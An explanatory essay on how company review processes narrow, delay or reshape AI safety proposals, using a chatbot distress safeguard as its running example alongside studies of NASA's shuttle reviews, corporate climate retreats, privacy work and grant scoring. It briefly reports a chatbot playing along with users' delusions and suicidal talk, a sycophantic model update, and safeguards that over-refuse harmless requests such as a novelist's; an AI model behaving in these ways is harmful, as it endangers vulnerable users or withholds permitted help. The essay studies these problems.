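# How Review Processes Turn Ambitious AI Safety Proposals into Product Mitigations

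## How a safety proposal becomes part of a product

AI companies employ people to find ways their systems could hurt someone and to suggest remedies. A *safety proposal* is a suggested remedy that nobody has yet agreed to build. A *mitigation* is a measure the company puts in place, such as a filter, a changed default or an access limit. A proposal goes through technical review, product planning and launch decisions before it becomes a mitigation, and people can change it at each stage. The result may protect fewer people than the proposal's author intended, but it may also work where the original would have failed. Sometimes the review stops an unsafe launch.

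Suppose a researcher at a company with a popular chatbot notices that the model sometimes plays along with users' delusions or talk of suicide. She proposes a safeguard that would read each conversation as it unfolds and, on detecting distress, pass it to a slower, more careful model that can point the user to a crisis line. The safeguard would be on by default for everyone.

### From research result to launch decision

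The head of her research group first decides whether the harm is large enough to justify more staff time, which requires defining the harm and counting how often it occurs. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has released a real safeguard of this kind. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) calculated in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times, that 0.07% amounted to 560,000 people. The definition is also open to argument, since clinicians who rated the chatbot's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

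Engineers then build a prototype and measure its error rate. Among a million users, 1,500 would be at risk (the 0.15% above). A hypothetical detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,200 people correctly and about 10,000 by mistake. Some of those mistakes lead to *over-refusal*, in which a model refuses a harmless request because a safeguard misclassifies it as harmful. For example, a novelist who asks for help with a suicide scene gets a hotline number. The engineers can require stronger signs before the software flags anyone, which reduces these mistakes but misses more people in danger. OpenAI acknowledges the same trade-off and accepts some false alarms in order to detect a useful share of cases. In a 2026 update, OpenAI tried to ease the trade-off by having the model interpret a message in light of earlier signs of distress in the conversation.

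The infrastructure team also estimates the computing cost and how many extra seconds users will wait. By OpenAI's estimate, about one ChatGPT message in 2,000 contains explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, so a detector that reads every message uses nearly all its computing on messages without them. Running the careful model adds further cost. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, from September 2025, announced a similar design, which sends conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before it answers), whichever model the user had picked. Product staff must then defend overriding the customer's choice of model.

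A product manager decides whether engineers will spend the coming quarter on the safeguard. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who did AI ethics work at eight technology companies. The interviewees reported that product teams plan two weeks to three months ahead and keep postponing safety work that is not among their formal goals. Legal risk was the strongest pressure against such delays. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who calls something a regulatory requirement can override any amount of disagreement among executives. Lawsuits add to the pressure from regulators. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. All of Ahlawat's interviewees worked on ethics, so the study lacks the product teams' own account of these negotiations.

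If the safeguard is included in the plan, the product team runs an *A/B test*, a trial in which some users get the new version and others the old one, so that analysts can compare their behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company looks at: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The document is a *post-mortem* of a faulty ChatGPT update in April 2025, a written account of what went wrong and what the company will change. By then, the share of users who came back each day or week had also become an important measure.

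Such a test detects the annoyance a distress safeguard causes more readily than the good it does. With 100,000 users in each group, only about 150 per group would show explicit signs of suicidal intent in a week. Any benefit to them will hardly move the averages, while mild annoyance among the other 99,850 will. The annoyance is real, and companies act on it. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* quotes an October 2025 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company's mental-health restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems" and announced that the company would relax them. The same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of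 the year.

The last step is the *launch gate*, where a product or model needs approval before it can go further. There, the executive in charge decides whether to ship the safeguard and whether the chatbot's next version may go out without it. The second decision depends on whether the company has a *blocking evaluation* for distress, a test whose failure is supposed to stop a launch, as opposed to one that only tracks progress. Either way, someone must accept the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after mitigations, for the launch to proceed. Companies differ in who that is. At companies where Ahlawat and colleagues found mature review processes, named people had to approve each of several stages, but the product side made the final call in disputes. A scientist at one such company, brought in three months before a major launch, recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find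 or what you think."

### How the proposal can change

Reviewers may also narrow a proposal instead of rejecting it. If they worry about false alarms, they may keep the safeguard but limit it to explicit statements of suicidal intent, leaving out hints, delusions and mania. The same scientist described a similar bargain over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs, but the product team saw that function as a selling point. They kept the function and applied the ethics team's stricter advice to other parts of the system.

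Another compromise is to make the safeguard opt-in, so that it works only for people who turn it on, which can take several steps. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature in which an adult user names another adult in the settings, who then has a week to accept. Only if that person accepts can signs of serious danger lead to an alert, and trained staff review the case before the alert goes out. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes a similar process, in which a parent sends an invitation and the teenager accepts it. Neither feature necessarily began as a broader proposal, since consent is valuable in itself when a safeguard involves writing to someone's relatives.

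Teams that postpone fixes usually schedule them for later releases. Ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that they would insist on the essential fixes before a release and spread the others over the next few, partly because nobody can fix every problem in a new technology in advance. The risk is that the postponed fixes have to compete with new features again at each release.

A proposal may also contain a rule, for instance that no new model ships if it handles distress worse than the last one. Planners can turn the rule into a measurement, so that the company runs the test, puts the score on a dashboard and ships the model whatever the score. Measurement is much easier to agree on because it doesn't interfere with anyone's goals, and Ahlawat's interviewees had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. One had got a fairness metric built into the company's A/B testing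 system but struggled to get colleagues to act on it. Sociologists would call this *decoupling*, a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what it does, or between what it does and the result it says it wants. A measurement can also become a rule. Before April 2025, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception mostly to track progress, but in the post-mortem it promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

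Simpler substitutes are also common. Instead of using the second model, the company could add a paragraph about distress to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. Ahlawat's interviewees called such measures "band-aids", and one guessed that product teams choose them nine times out of ten when nobody from the ethics side is involved. Another recalled that a company-wide list of blocked words, introduced before public demonstrations, broke other systems. Quick fixes can still be useful, however. When OpenAI saw that its April update was harmful, it changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about a day.

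Reviewers can also reject a proposal. A manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a fix carries no legal risk in the near or medium term and badly hurts product results, there is "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Projects for small groups of users also struggled, because teams justified their work by the number of people it reached. A distress safeguard has the same problem because it serves a small group. But some proposals deserve rejection, including any safeguard that upsets more vulnerable people than it helps.

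### A formula for what is left

The *protective effect* of a mitigation is the share of a given harm that it prevents in actual use. A rough estimate multiplies three shares:

protective effect = share of harmful cases covered × share of users for whom it is on × effectiveness when on

"Effectiveness when on" means the share of covered cases in which the safeguard prevents the harm. Every number in the following table is invented.

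| Version of the distress safeguard | Cases covered | Users with it on | Effectiveness when on | Protective effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proposal | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 72% |
| Weaker but broad (system prompt only) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Narrowed, on by default | 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 | 36% |
| Narrowed and opt-in, 5% uptake | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.8% |
| Never shipped | – | – | – | 0% |

The simpler substitute slightly outperforms the narrowed version of the good safeguard, which isn't obvious from their descriptions. Delay can reduce the benefit as much as narrowing does. If the full version ships six months late and the harm falls evenly over the year, it prevents 36% of that year's harm, the same share the narrowed version would have prevented had it been in place from the first day.

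Switching from default to opt-in weakens the safeguard by far the most, and an uptake of 5% is not too pessimistic. Snapchat told the US Senate in 2024 that parents had linked to 400,000 teenagers' accounts through its supervision tools, out of about 60 million daily users under 18, according to the news report *Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools*. At that rate, 0.7%, the narrowed safeguard would prevent about 0.25% of the harm instead of the 1.8% in the table. On X, formerly Twitter, 2.6% of active users had two-factor login (a second proof of identity besides the password) in late 2021, according to X's *Account Security*. Some opt-in tools do better: 47% of parents in a US survey made full use of the parental controls available to them (Greenfield, 2025, *Parents are worried about their kids' smartphone use*). At that rate the narrowed safeguard would prevent 17% of the harm.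 Google instead turned on two-factor login by default for more than 150 million people, and break-ins to their accounts fell by half, according to Kim (2022), *Making you safer with 2SV*. This is the company's own figure, with no comparison group, but it covers many people who would probably never have opened the settings page.

The third share is the hardest to determine. OpenAI estimates that its 2025 safeguard led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards, depending on the kind of distress. This figure measures improvement in replies rather than harm prevented, so it cannot be used directly in the formula.

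Even with good numbers, the formula misleads if the people at risk differ from everyone else, because uptake among all users may then be a poor guide to whether the safeguard is on in the harmful cases. Labouliere, Kleinman and Gould (2015), in *When Self-Reliance Is Not Safe*, surveyed 2,145 pupils at six schools in New York State. Among those who said they solved their problems alone all the time, 13.6% had clinically significant suicidal thoughts, compared with 5.7% of the others. The self-reliant group turned less to parents and friends but more to anonymous online forums and chat rooms. Teenagers like these might well confide in a chatbot and never link a parent's account to it.

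Ghosh, Tack and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, ran online focus groups with 30 young adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Participants held back from asking for help because they did not want to burden people close to them or have those people watch them for warning signs. An alert to a trusted contact risks both. In the survey that Greenfield reports, parents whose children spent more time on screens were also less likely to use the controls. None of this research tested a chatbot safeguard, and people at risk may instead be more likely to sign up if they know that crises recur. But if uptake is 5% overall and 1% among people at risk, the protective effect drops from 1.8% to 0.36%.

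The formula fails in a different way for rare catastrophes. Across thousands of distressed conversations, a safeguard that works 72% of the time prevents roughly 72% of the harm. But someone seeking help with a biological weapon needs to succeed only once and can keep trying. If a filter stops 72% of attempts, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is about 81%. Companies often handle such dangers under a *safety framework*, a published policy on how the company tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. A framework may set a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. It may also call for a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

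To judge what a review did to a proposal, one has to compare the shipped version with both the proposal and no mitigation at all. The narrowed opt-in safeguard keeps only a fortieth of the protection that the researcher proposed, but it still prevents some harm that would otherwise have happened. The comparison with the proposal is less certain, because the 72% was a forecast from a prototype. If false alarms had forced the company to withdraw the full safeguard within a month, the version that reviewers cut down to 36% would have protected more people.

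## What sociology predicts when organisations review risky designs

Sociologists studied what organisations do with protective measures long before AI companies hired safety staff. They looked at schools, hospitals, a space agency and large corporations, and disagree about why such measures shrink. Some blame outside pressure to look responsible, while others point to how engineers interpret ambiguous data or to the business language employees have to use to be heard. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. An outside inspector can expose a safety policy that executives keep for show, but may well be persuaded that a product is safe if everyone involved sincerely believes it is.

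### Policies that exist on paper

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why formal bureaucracy kept spreading when researchers kept finding that organisations broke their own rules. They argued that bureaucracy gives organisations legitimacy. Laws, courts, professions and public opinion define what a responsible organisation should have, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. An organisation that has these things gains trust, money and protection from blame, whether or not they work. Meyer and Rowan call these shared ideas "myths", meaning that people take them for granted without checking their results. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which shields a company from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

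General rules can be a poor fit for particular cases. A standard treatment may make little sense for a given patient, and a bus company has to serve a required route even if hardly anyone rides. Managers could defy the rule and lose support, or follow it to the letter and let the work suffer. They could also admit that the rule doesn't fit, which discredits it, or promise a reform, which discredits the way they work now. Meyer and Rowan expect them to keep the rule and let staff work around it, which is called decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals whom they rarely check, set vague goals and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, for instance, aim to treat patients rather than to cure them. Colleagues assume that everyone else is doing the job properly and politely overlook signs to the contrary, which Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence.

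This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan describe the resulting good faith as "in no way fraudulent" and note that committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society better or worse in the long run.

The theory implies that decoupling will be worst where results are hard to judge. An education, for example, is harder to inspect than a car. An AI company should therefore keep closer to its policy on failures that users notice at once than on harms that are rare or private. The theory also predicts that managers will keep inspection to a minimum. Meyer and Rowan would be wrong about companies that were under strong pressure to have safety policies but regularly measured the results and published the bad ones. OpenAI's published estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis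 or suicidal intent count somewhat against the theory, although they measure the size of the problem rather than the effect of the safeguards. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) fits the theory better, since it found that AI companies' accounts of changes to their safety frameworks failed to identify weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones.

Decoupling is not inevitable, however. *Explaining Institutional Decoupling* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) followed large US corporations that adopted plans to buy back their own shares at a time when investors wanted proof of control over managers. Over six years, companies were more likely to leave these plans unexecuted when top executives had more power over the board. Boards that can stand up to executives may thus prevent decoupling.

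*Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinationals and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some did it deliberately. In others, the gap emerged because local units improvised responses without central coordination. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the gap alone whether anyone intended it.

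A company can also do everything its policy requires and still fail to achieve the policy's goal. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this means–ends decoupling, to distinguish it from the gap between policy and practice that Meyer and Rowan described. They argue that means–ends decoupling is now more common and more consequential, because demands for accountability make it harder to adopt a policy without carrying it out.

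Suppose a chatbot company promises to test how every new model responds to users in distress. If nobody runs the test, practice falls short of policy. If staff run it every time but the score has little to do with what happens to users afterwards, the practice fails to serve the goal. Inspectors can discover a missing test by asking for the records, but a weak test is much harder to discover because someone would have to track what happened to users.

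Bromley and Powell expect that when organisations try to monitor work whose effects they cannot see, their internal structures grow more complex, they reform themselves continually, and they often divert resources from their core goals. For an AI company, this would mean more reviewers, longer reports and frequent new versions of the safety framework, with no matching fall in harm. The prediction is wrong if harm falls as the compliance work grows. Checking it requires outcome data, which are scarcest in the cases the theory is about.

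Closing one gap can also widen the other. Inspectors who want proof of compliance tend to favour uniform rules they can check, but such rules fit varied cases badly. For example, a rule that the chatbot must give a hotline number whenever a user mentions suicide is easy to audit, but it is a poor way to respond to a parent who has lost a child to suicide.

### How NASA's reviews came to accept a known flaw

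The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to hold back hot gas at a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Company managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

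In *System Effects* (2005), the sociologist Diane Vaughan draws on her long study of the Challenger accident to describe how engineers and managers repeatedly examined O-ring damage over several years and judged it safe to fly. They used a demanding review procedure and mostly followed its rules. On her account, the managers did not knowingly gamble, although it can look as if they did.

NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four levels. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), a launch started at Level IV and moved up to Level I.

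**Level IV** consisted of the contractors, each of which certified in writing that its part of the shuttle was ready to fly. Thiokol's engineers were therefore the first to decide what a damaged O-ring meant. Such damage first appeared on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) reconstructs a sequence that recurred from then on. Engineers noticed a sign of danger and formally acknowledged it. They ran tests and calculations and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle flew, and its safe return became evidence for the next review.

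Each step made sense to the people who took it. The shuttle came back from every mission with unexpected damage to many parts, so damage alone was not alarming. Sometimes a flight with little or no erosion followed one with eroded O-rings, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Sometimes the damage was worse than expected but the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur, as with a launch after record cold in January 1985. Eventually erosion occurred so often that engineers took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from expected performance as normal, and only outsiders find it shocking, usually after an accident.

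**Level III** consisted of the NASA project managers who received the contractors' certificates. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama was responsible for the boosters, and its managers also presented their case to the center's director. In 1985, after hot gas had burned through a primary O-ring, Marshall's booster manager imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until the problem was resolved. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The constraint was much like a blocking evaluation at an AI company, but because of the waivers it recorded the problem without stopping any of those flights.

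**Level II** was the manager of the whole shuttle programme, at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. He had to weigh the certificates for the engines, boosters, fuel tank and orbiter together. Johnson had many safety engineers, but the Presidential Commission found that they lacked the necessary expertise on Marshall's hardware.

**Level I** was a conference under NASA's Associate Administrator for Space Flight. The chief engineer, the center directors and senior contractors attended. The chief engineer had a staff of 20, one of whom spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality assurance, and another a tenth. According to Vaughan, the review was adversarial and open to all, but participants argued from data that the project groups had supplied. She writes that the review "ratified" the pattern of flying with damage when it could have reversed it.

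Vaughan uses the term *structural secrecy* for the way an organisation's division of labour hides the seriousness of a problem from those responsible for oversight, without anyone covering it up. In her account, people throughout NASA knew that O-rings eroded, but those at the top had no independent reason to think the erosion was dangerous. NASA's own safety staff could not run tests to challenge the engineers' assessments, and they were funded by the organisation they oversaw. An outside safety panel was more independent but rarely visited.

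The Presidential Commission put more blame on individuals. It concluded that managers had tended to solve problems internally instead of reporting them upwards, and that NASA had minimised the joint problems in management briefings. It also found that the top officials at Levels I and II did not know about the launch constraint or the waivers. This is a difficulty for Vaughan's account, because officials who knew about the waivers would have known how serious the problem was. The two accounts are still compatible if senior officials knew about the erosion but not about the formal bar on flying.

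Vaughan's theory predicts that reviewers will stop a launch if a threat is clear but approve it if the threat is ambiguous. NASA grounded shuttles for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. The theory would be wrong if senior reviewers regularly overruled engineers about recurring, ambiguous flaws without new evidence. A company's reviewers would be in a similar position if an AI model behaved oddly in testing and then went through several releases without a visible incident.

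The theory also implies that replacing the managers will not help for long, and NASA's experience is consistent with this. After 1986 it moved or retired the managers responsible, let engineers attend the entire review and had astronauts sign the final approval. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven after insulating foam from the fuel tank struck the wing. Foam had been coming off the tank for years without a disaster. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) reports that safety staff had frequently accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis.

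The close parallel between the two accidents is not independent confirmation of Vaughan's research, because she worked on the Board's staff and the Board used that research to compare them. NASA also never fully carried out the 1986 recommendations, since local safety offices still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. Columbia therefore shows that a partial reform failed, but not how a truly independent safety office would have performed.

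### How climate promises became business as usual

Unlike the NASA engineers, who misjudged a danger, the business leaders in Christopher Wright and Daniel Nyberg's research had publicly acknowledged the danger of climate change and still retreated. *An Inconvenient Truth* (2017) follows five large corporations in Australia from 2005 to 2015, in banking, insurance, manufacturing, media and energy. All five had presented themselves as leaders on climate change. Wright and Nyberg, who summarised the research in LSE Business Review as *We can't rely on corporations to save us* (2018), divide the retreat into three stages.

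In the *framing* stage, executives described climate change as a strategic business issue. They talked about innovation, opportunity and win-win outcomes, and avoided mentioning sacrifice or regulation. The companies could now discuss climate change, but they had dropped the possibility of having to stop a profitable activity.

Critics then asked what the rhetoric meant in practice. In the *localising* stage, managers answered with energy savings, "green" products and staff campaigns, which they justified by the money saved, the sales made and employees' enthusiasm. Much of this was real work, and some of it presumably cut emissions. But managers no longer judged programmes by their effect on the climate, so a programme could succeed by every measure the company used without reducing the company's contribution to the problem.

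The *normalising* stage began when shareholders, politicians and other managers questioned the cost. New chief executives wanted to return to the core business, and Australia repealed its carbon tax. Companies cut their climate programmes or merged them into vaguer ones for "sustainability" or "resilience". By then the programmes had lost their separate budgets and much of their purpose.

In this account, criticism drives every stage of the process. Managers respond to complaints that a promise is vague by turning to concrete projects, then retreat to ordinary business when critics complain that the projects cost too much. The theory predicts that only measures that pay for themselves will survive a change of leadership. A company that kept an expensive voluntary commitment through a bad year and a new chief executive would be a counterexample. Wright and Nyberg chose companies with unusually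 bold public commitments, in a country whose climate policy reversed sharply, so the decline may be steeper than elsewhere. The study also has no comparison group of companies that kept their promises, so it cannot show how common the pattern is.

### Speaking the language of the business

The framing stage often starts with an employee who wants something done. *Selling Issues to Top Management* (Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford, 1993) uses the term *issue selling* for middle managers' attempts to get an issue onto their superiors' agenda. Executives have time for few issues, so a seller has to choose the right moment, find allies and present the issue as important to the business.

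Ahlawat and colleagues review many examples from technology companies. Designers who care about people with unusual needs present those people as an untapped market. Privacy and security staff describe their concerns as business risks or product defects. AI ethics teams add their questions to a privacy review that product teams already have to pass, which avoids a dispute over adding a new review.

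These tactics can get attention for a concern that would otherwise be ignored, but the way a safeguard is justified also affects what counts as a solution. Suppose a researcher presents a safeguard for distressed users as protection against lawsuits. Once the lawyers decide that a warning message and a hotline number are enough, she has lost her argument for the more expensive parts. If she presents it as a way to improve product quality, colleagues will compare the problem it addresses with other quality problems, most of which affect more users. The theory predicts that the shipped version will cover the harms named in the business case and omit the rest. It is wrong if teams regularly build protections without a business case.

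The compromise may not always be necessary. David Mayer and colleagues found in *The Money or the Morals?* (2019) that moral arguments could persuade managers when employees tied them to the organisation's own values. Companies with a public mission to make AI safe might be unusually good places to try this.

Privacy work provides a longer record of what happens after companies give such concerns their own department. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers whom their peers considered leaders, in research that led to *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). These officers treated the letter of the law as a minimum and asked what customers would expect. They also changed how their companies worked through internal audits and dedicated engineering teams. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute these practices to a combination of active regulators, laws that forced companies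 to disclose data breaches, and a profession whose members learned from one another.

Ari Waldman is much more pessimistic in *Industry Unbound* (2021), which draws on interviews and fieldwork in the technology industry. In his account, privacy laws require companies to show that they followed a procedure, and companies respond with assessments, records and training. Managers limit how much contact privacy staff have with product teams. Sincere people fill in the forms and come to regard the finished form as privacy protection, while the product keeps collecting data. Ahlawat and colleagues quote his conclusion that such work "ends up serving corporate surveillance interests".

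The two sides partly studied different people. Bamberger and Mulligan spoke to respected privacy officers near the top of their companies. For an earlier study, *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman talked to engineers and other designers and found that privacy barely figured in their work. As Meyer and Rowan would expect, a privacy officer can honestly describe a good policy that the company's engineers have never heard of. But leading companies show what is possible, and Waldman's findings do not refute that.

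Neither Waldman nor Bamberger and Mulligan directly measured whether products changed, for example by comparing how much personal data products collected before and after a privacy team arrived. If Waldman is right, paperwork will grow while default settings and data collection stay much the same. If Bamberger and Mulligan are right, products will change where privacy engineers work alongside the teams that build them. Someone with access to old and new versions of the products could test these predictions.

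### The case for review

Original proposals are often wrong, though most of these theories treat them as the standard and any revision as a loss. A researcher who has spent a year on suicidal users has little reason to count the novelists her detector will interrupt. In the opening example, most of the people the detector flagged were not at risk. The specialisation that Vaughan blames for hiding problems also brings in reviewers who may catch what the researcher missed. An engineer may notice that the safeguard slows every reply, and a clinician may notice that a sudden change of tone could frighten the people it is meant to help. A lawyer may see that storing a record of users' crises creates a new danger.

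The evidence for the pessimistic theories is also skewed, because researchers tend to study failures, as Vaughan did with two accidents. NASA's reviewers dealt with unexpected damage on every mission, and an agency that stopped for each ambiguous sign would never have flown. Vaughan herself warns that hindsight draws attention to harmful decisions, while the mistakes that reforms prevented go unnoticed. The record is compatible with improvement after Challenger. The shuttle flew 24 times before that disaster, then made 87 safe flights before the second. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 25 per flight, the probability of 87 successes in a row would have been about 3%. But the risk before Challenger may have been lower, and at 1 in 50 the probability would have been 17%. NASA had also redesigned the booster joint, so part of any improvement was due to better hardware.

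Routine procedures also have the advantage of outlasting the people who introduced them. In Wright and Nyberg's companies, new chief executives undid commitments that had depended on their predecessors' enthusiasm. An automated test runs whether or not anyone in charge cares about it. Security specialists have made use of this by building code-testing tools that developers adopt for convenience. Even a policy that executives adopted for show gives employees a text to quote in meetings and creates jobs for people who may take it more seriously than the executives did.

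Some of the best outcome data on a simple safety routine comes from surgical checklists, which seem to have helped much more in some places than in others. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009) that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced the checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), David Urbach and colleagues examined 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had pushed for the checklist, and found that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance. These hospitals reported almost always using the checklist, but staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks, or the hospitals may already have been doing most of the checks before it was introduced.

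Whether review improves a proposal also depends on how quickly reviewers learn that they were wrong. A company that ships an overcautious safeguard gets complaints about false alarms within days. A missed warning sign may lead to no complaint, or to a lawsuit years later. Even well-intentioned reviewers will therefore get better at removing excessive caution than at noticing when there is too little.

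The table applies each view to a safety proposal at an AI company.

| View | What should survive review | What review should remove |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer and Rowan | A written policy and a safety team | Inspection that could reveal poor results |
| Bromley and Powell | Tests, reports and frequent revisions of the policy | A clear link between that work and less harm |
| Vaughan | The power to stop a launch over an obvious danger | Action on ambiguous flaws that earlier releases seemed to tolerate |
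| Wright and Nyberg | Measures that save money or attract customers | Costly measures, once leaders or politics change |
| Issue selling | Protection against harms named in the business case | Protection against harms that no business argument covers |
| Waldman | Assessments, records and training | Changes to the product's design and defaults |
| Bamberger and Mulligan | Design changes, where specialists work with product teams under outside pressure | Little of substance while that pressure lasts |
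| The case for review | A workable version, and routines that outlast their champions | Errors, excessive false alarms and unaffordable parts |

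## Experiments on how expert reviewers treat ambitious proposals

When a company scales back a safety proposal, outsiders can rarely tell whether the reviewers objected to its ambition or found a real flaw. Experiments make these explanations easier to distinguish because researchers can randomly assign the same proposal to different reviewers and control what each sees. Two large experiments took place in medical research, where universities ask experts to score research proposals.

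### How experts score new ideas

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues worked with an American medical school on a grant competition for ideas on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. The competition drew 150 proposals of about six pages each. Each of 142 researchers at the school scored about 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores. The reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

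To measure novelty, the team had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. They then checked whether each pair of a proposal's keywords had already appeared together in an article in PubMed, a database of published medical research. Twelve keywords make 66 pairs, so if 33 of those pairs had never appeared together, the proposal's share of new pairs was 50%. The team ranked the proposals by this share.

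Reviewers scored the most novel proposals an estimated 2.67 points below the least novel, about one standard deviation of all the scores. Scores at first rose with novelty, so reviewers did not dislike novelty as such. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

This estimate is less certain than it looks. A proposal's novelty can't be changed while the rest of it stays the same, so Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for topic, format and the author's publication record. They had the necessary data for only 689 scores, or roughly 50 proposals at about 14 reviewers each. Novelty and scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.03) before any adjustment, so the penalty appears only after adjusting, though it remained when they added further controls. Very novel proposals may also deserve lower scores, which the team say they cannot rule out because they had no measure of the proposals'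 true quality.

Boudreau and colleagues have stronger evidence on expertise because they assigned the reviewers at random. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, and the closest reviewers scored about one point below the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because anyone can see what a proposal promises, but only specialists notice what is wrong with it. Rivalry is a less likely explanation, since reviewers were no harsher on proposals that were both close to their own work and highly novel.

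A company could easily have security specialists score a proposed safeguard and generalists score a competing feature. The safeguard would then score about a point lower even if the two were equally good. Using generalists for both would be fairer but would lose the specialists' knowledge. Boudreau and colleagues suggest correcting the scores statistically for each reviewer's harshness and distance from the topic.

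Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that funding agencies disadvantage novel ideas by taking a simple average of reviewers' scores, because such ideas are less likely to get high ratings from everyone. That would be a reason to fund some proposals that a few reviewers love and others hate. But in the endocrine competition, reviewers scored novel proposals lower than familiar ones without disagreeing more about them, so a rule that favoured divisive proposals would have done little for the novel ones.

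### What reviewers do with each other's scores

Reviewers in the endocrine competition worked alone, whereas people in a launch meeting hear one another's objections. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) studied how seeing other reviewers' scores affects a reviewer's own, using two medical grant competitions with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. One competition was for computational approaches to health problems and the other for microbiome research, with awards of up to $50,000. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw a range of scores that supposedly came from other experts but that the experimenters had made up. They could then change their own score.

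On average, reviewers lowered their own score by 0.73 points after seeing lower scores from others and raised it by 0.46 after seeing higher ones, on scales with a maximum of 8 or 9. Reviewers in a small control group saw only their own scores again, and none of them changed anything.

Part of this gap may come from reviewers' initial scores. A reviewer who had given a very high score could only see lower ones and had more room to lower their own. Among reviewers who started in the middle of the scale, and so could have seen either higher or lower scores, those who saw lower scores dropped theirs by 0.66 and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.50, compared with reviewers who saw scores like their own. The gap is smaller in this group but remains.

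Reviewers in the microbiome competition also explained their decisions. Those who saw scores lower than their own wrote more about the proposal itself and tended to look for weaknesses they had missed. One saw scores of 1–3, cut their own from 5 to 3 and complained that the applicants had not controlled for a confounding factor. Reviewers who saw higher or similar scores were more likely to write that they trusted their own judgement or agreed with the others.

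This can favour safe proposals. Suppose three reviewers give a safe proposal 6, 6 and 6 and a bold one 9, 6 and 3, so that both average 6. After the reviewers compare scores, the one who gave the 9 lowers it by 0.73 and the one who gave the 3 raises it by 0.46, which brings the bold proposal's average down to about 5.9. The safe proposal now ranks higher, but a difference of a tenth of a point matters only when proposals have close scores.

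Lane and colleagues define a conservative choice as one with few weaknesses, but did not measure how risky the proposals were. They also looked at cases where the invented scores happened to match other reviewers' real scores. In these cases, reviewers lowered 25% of their scores and raised 9%, which would have changed 40% of the winning proposals. The 40% figure probably reflects fragile rankings more than caution, because this subset had only about two scores per proposal.

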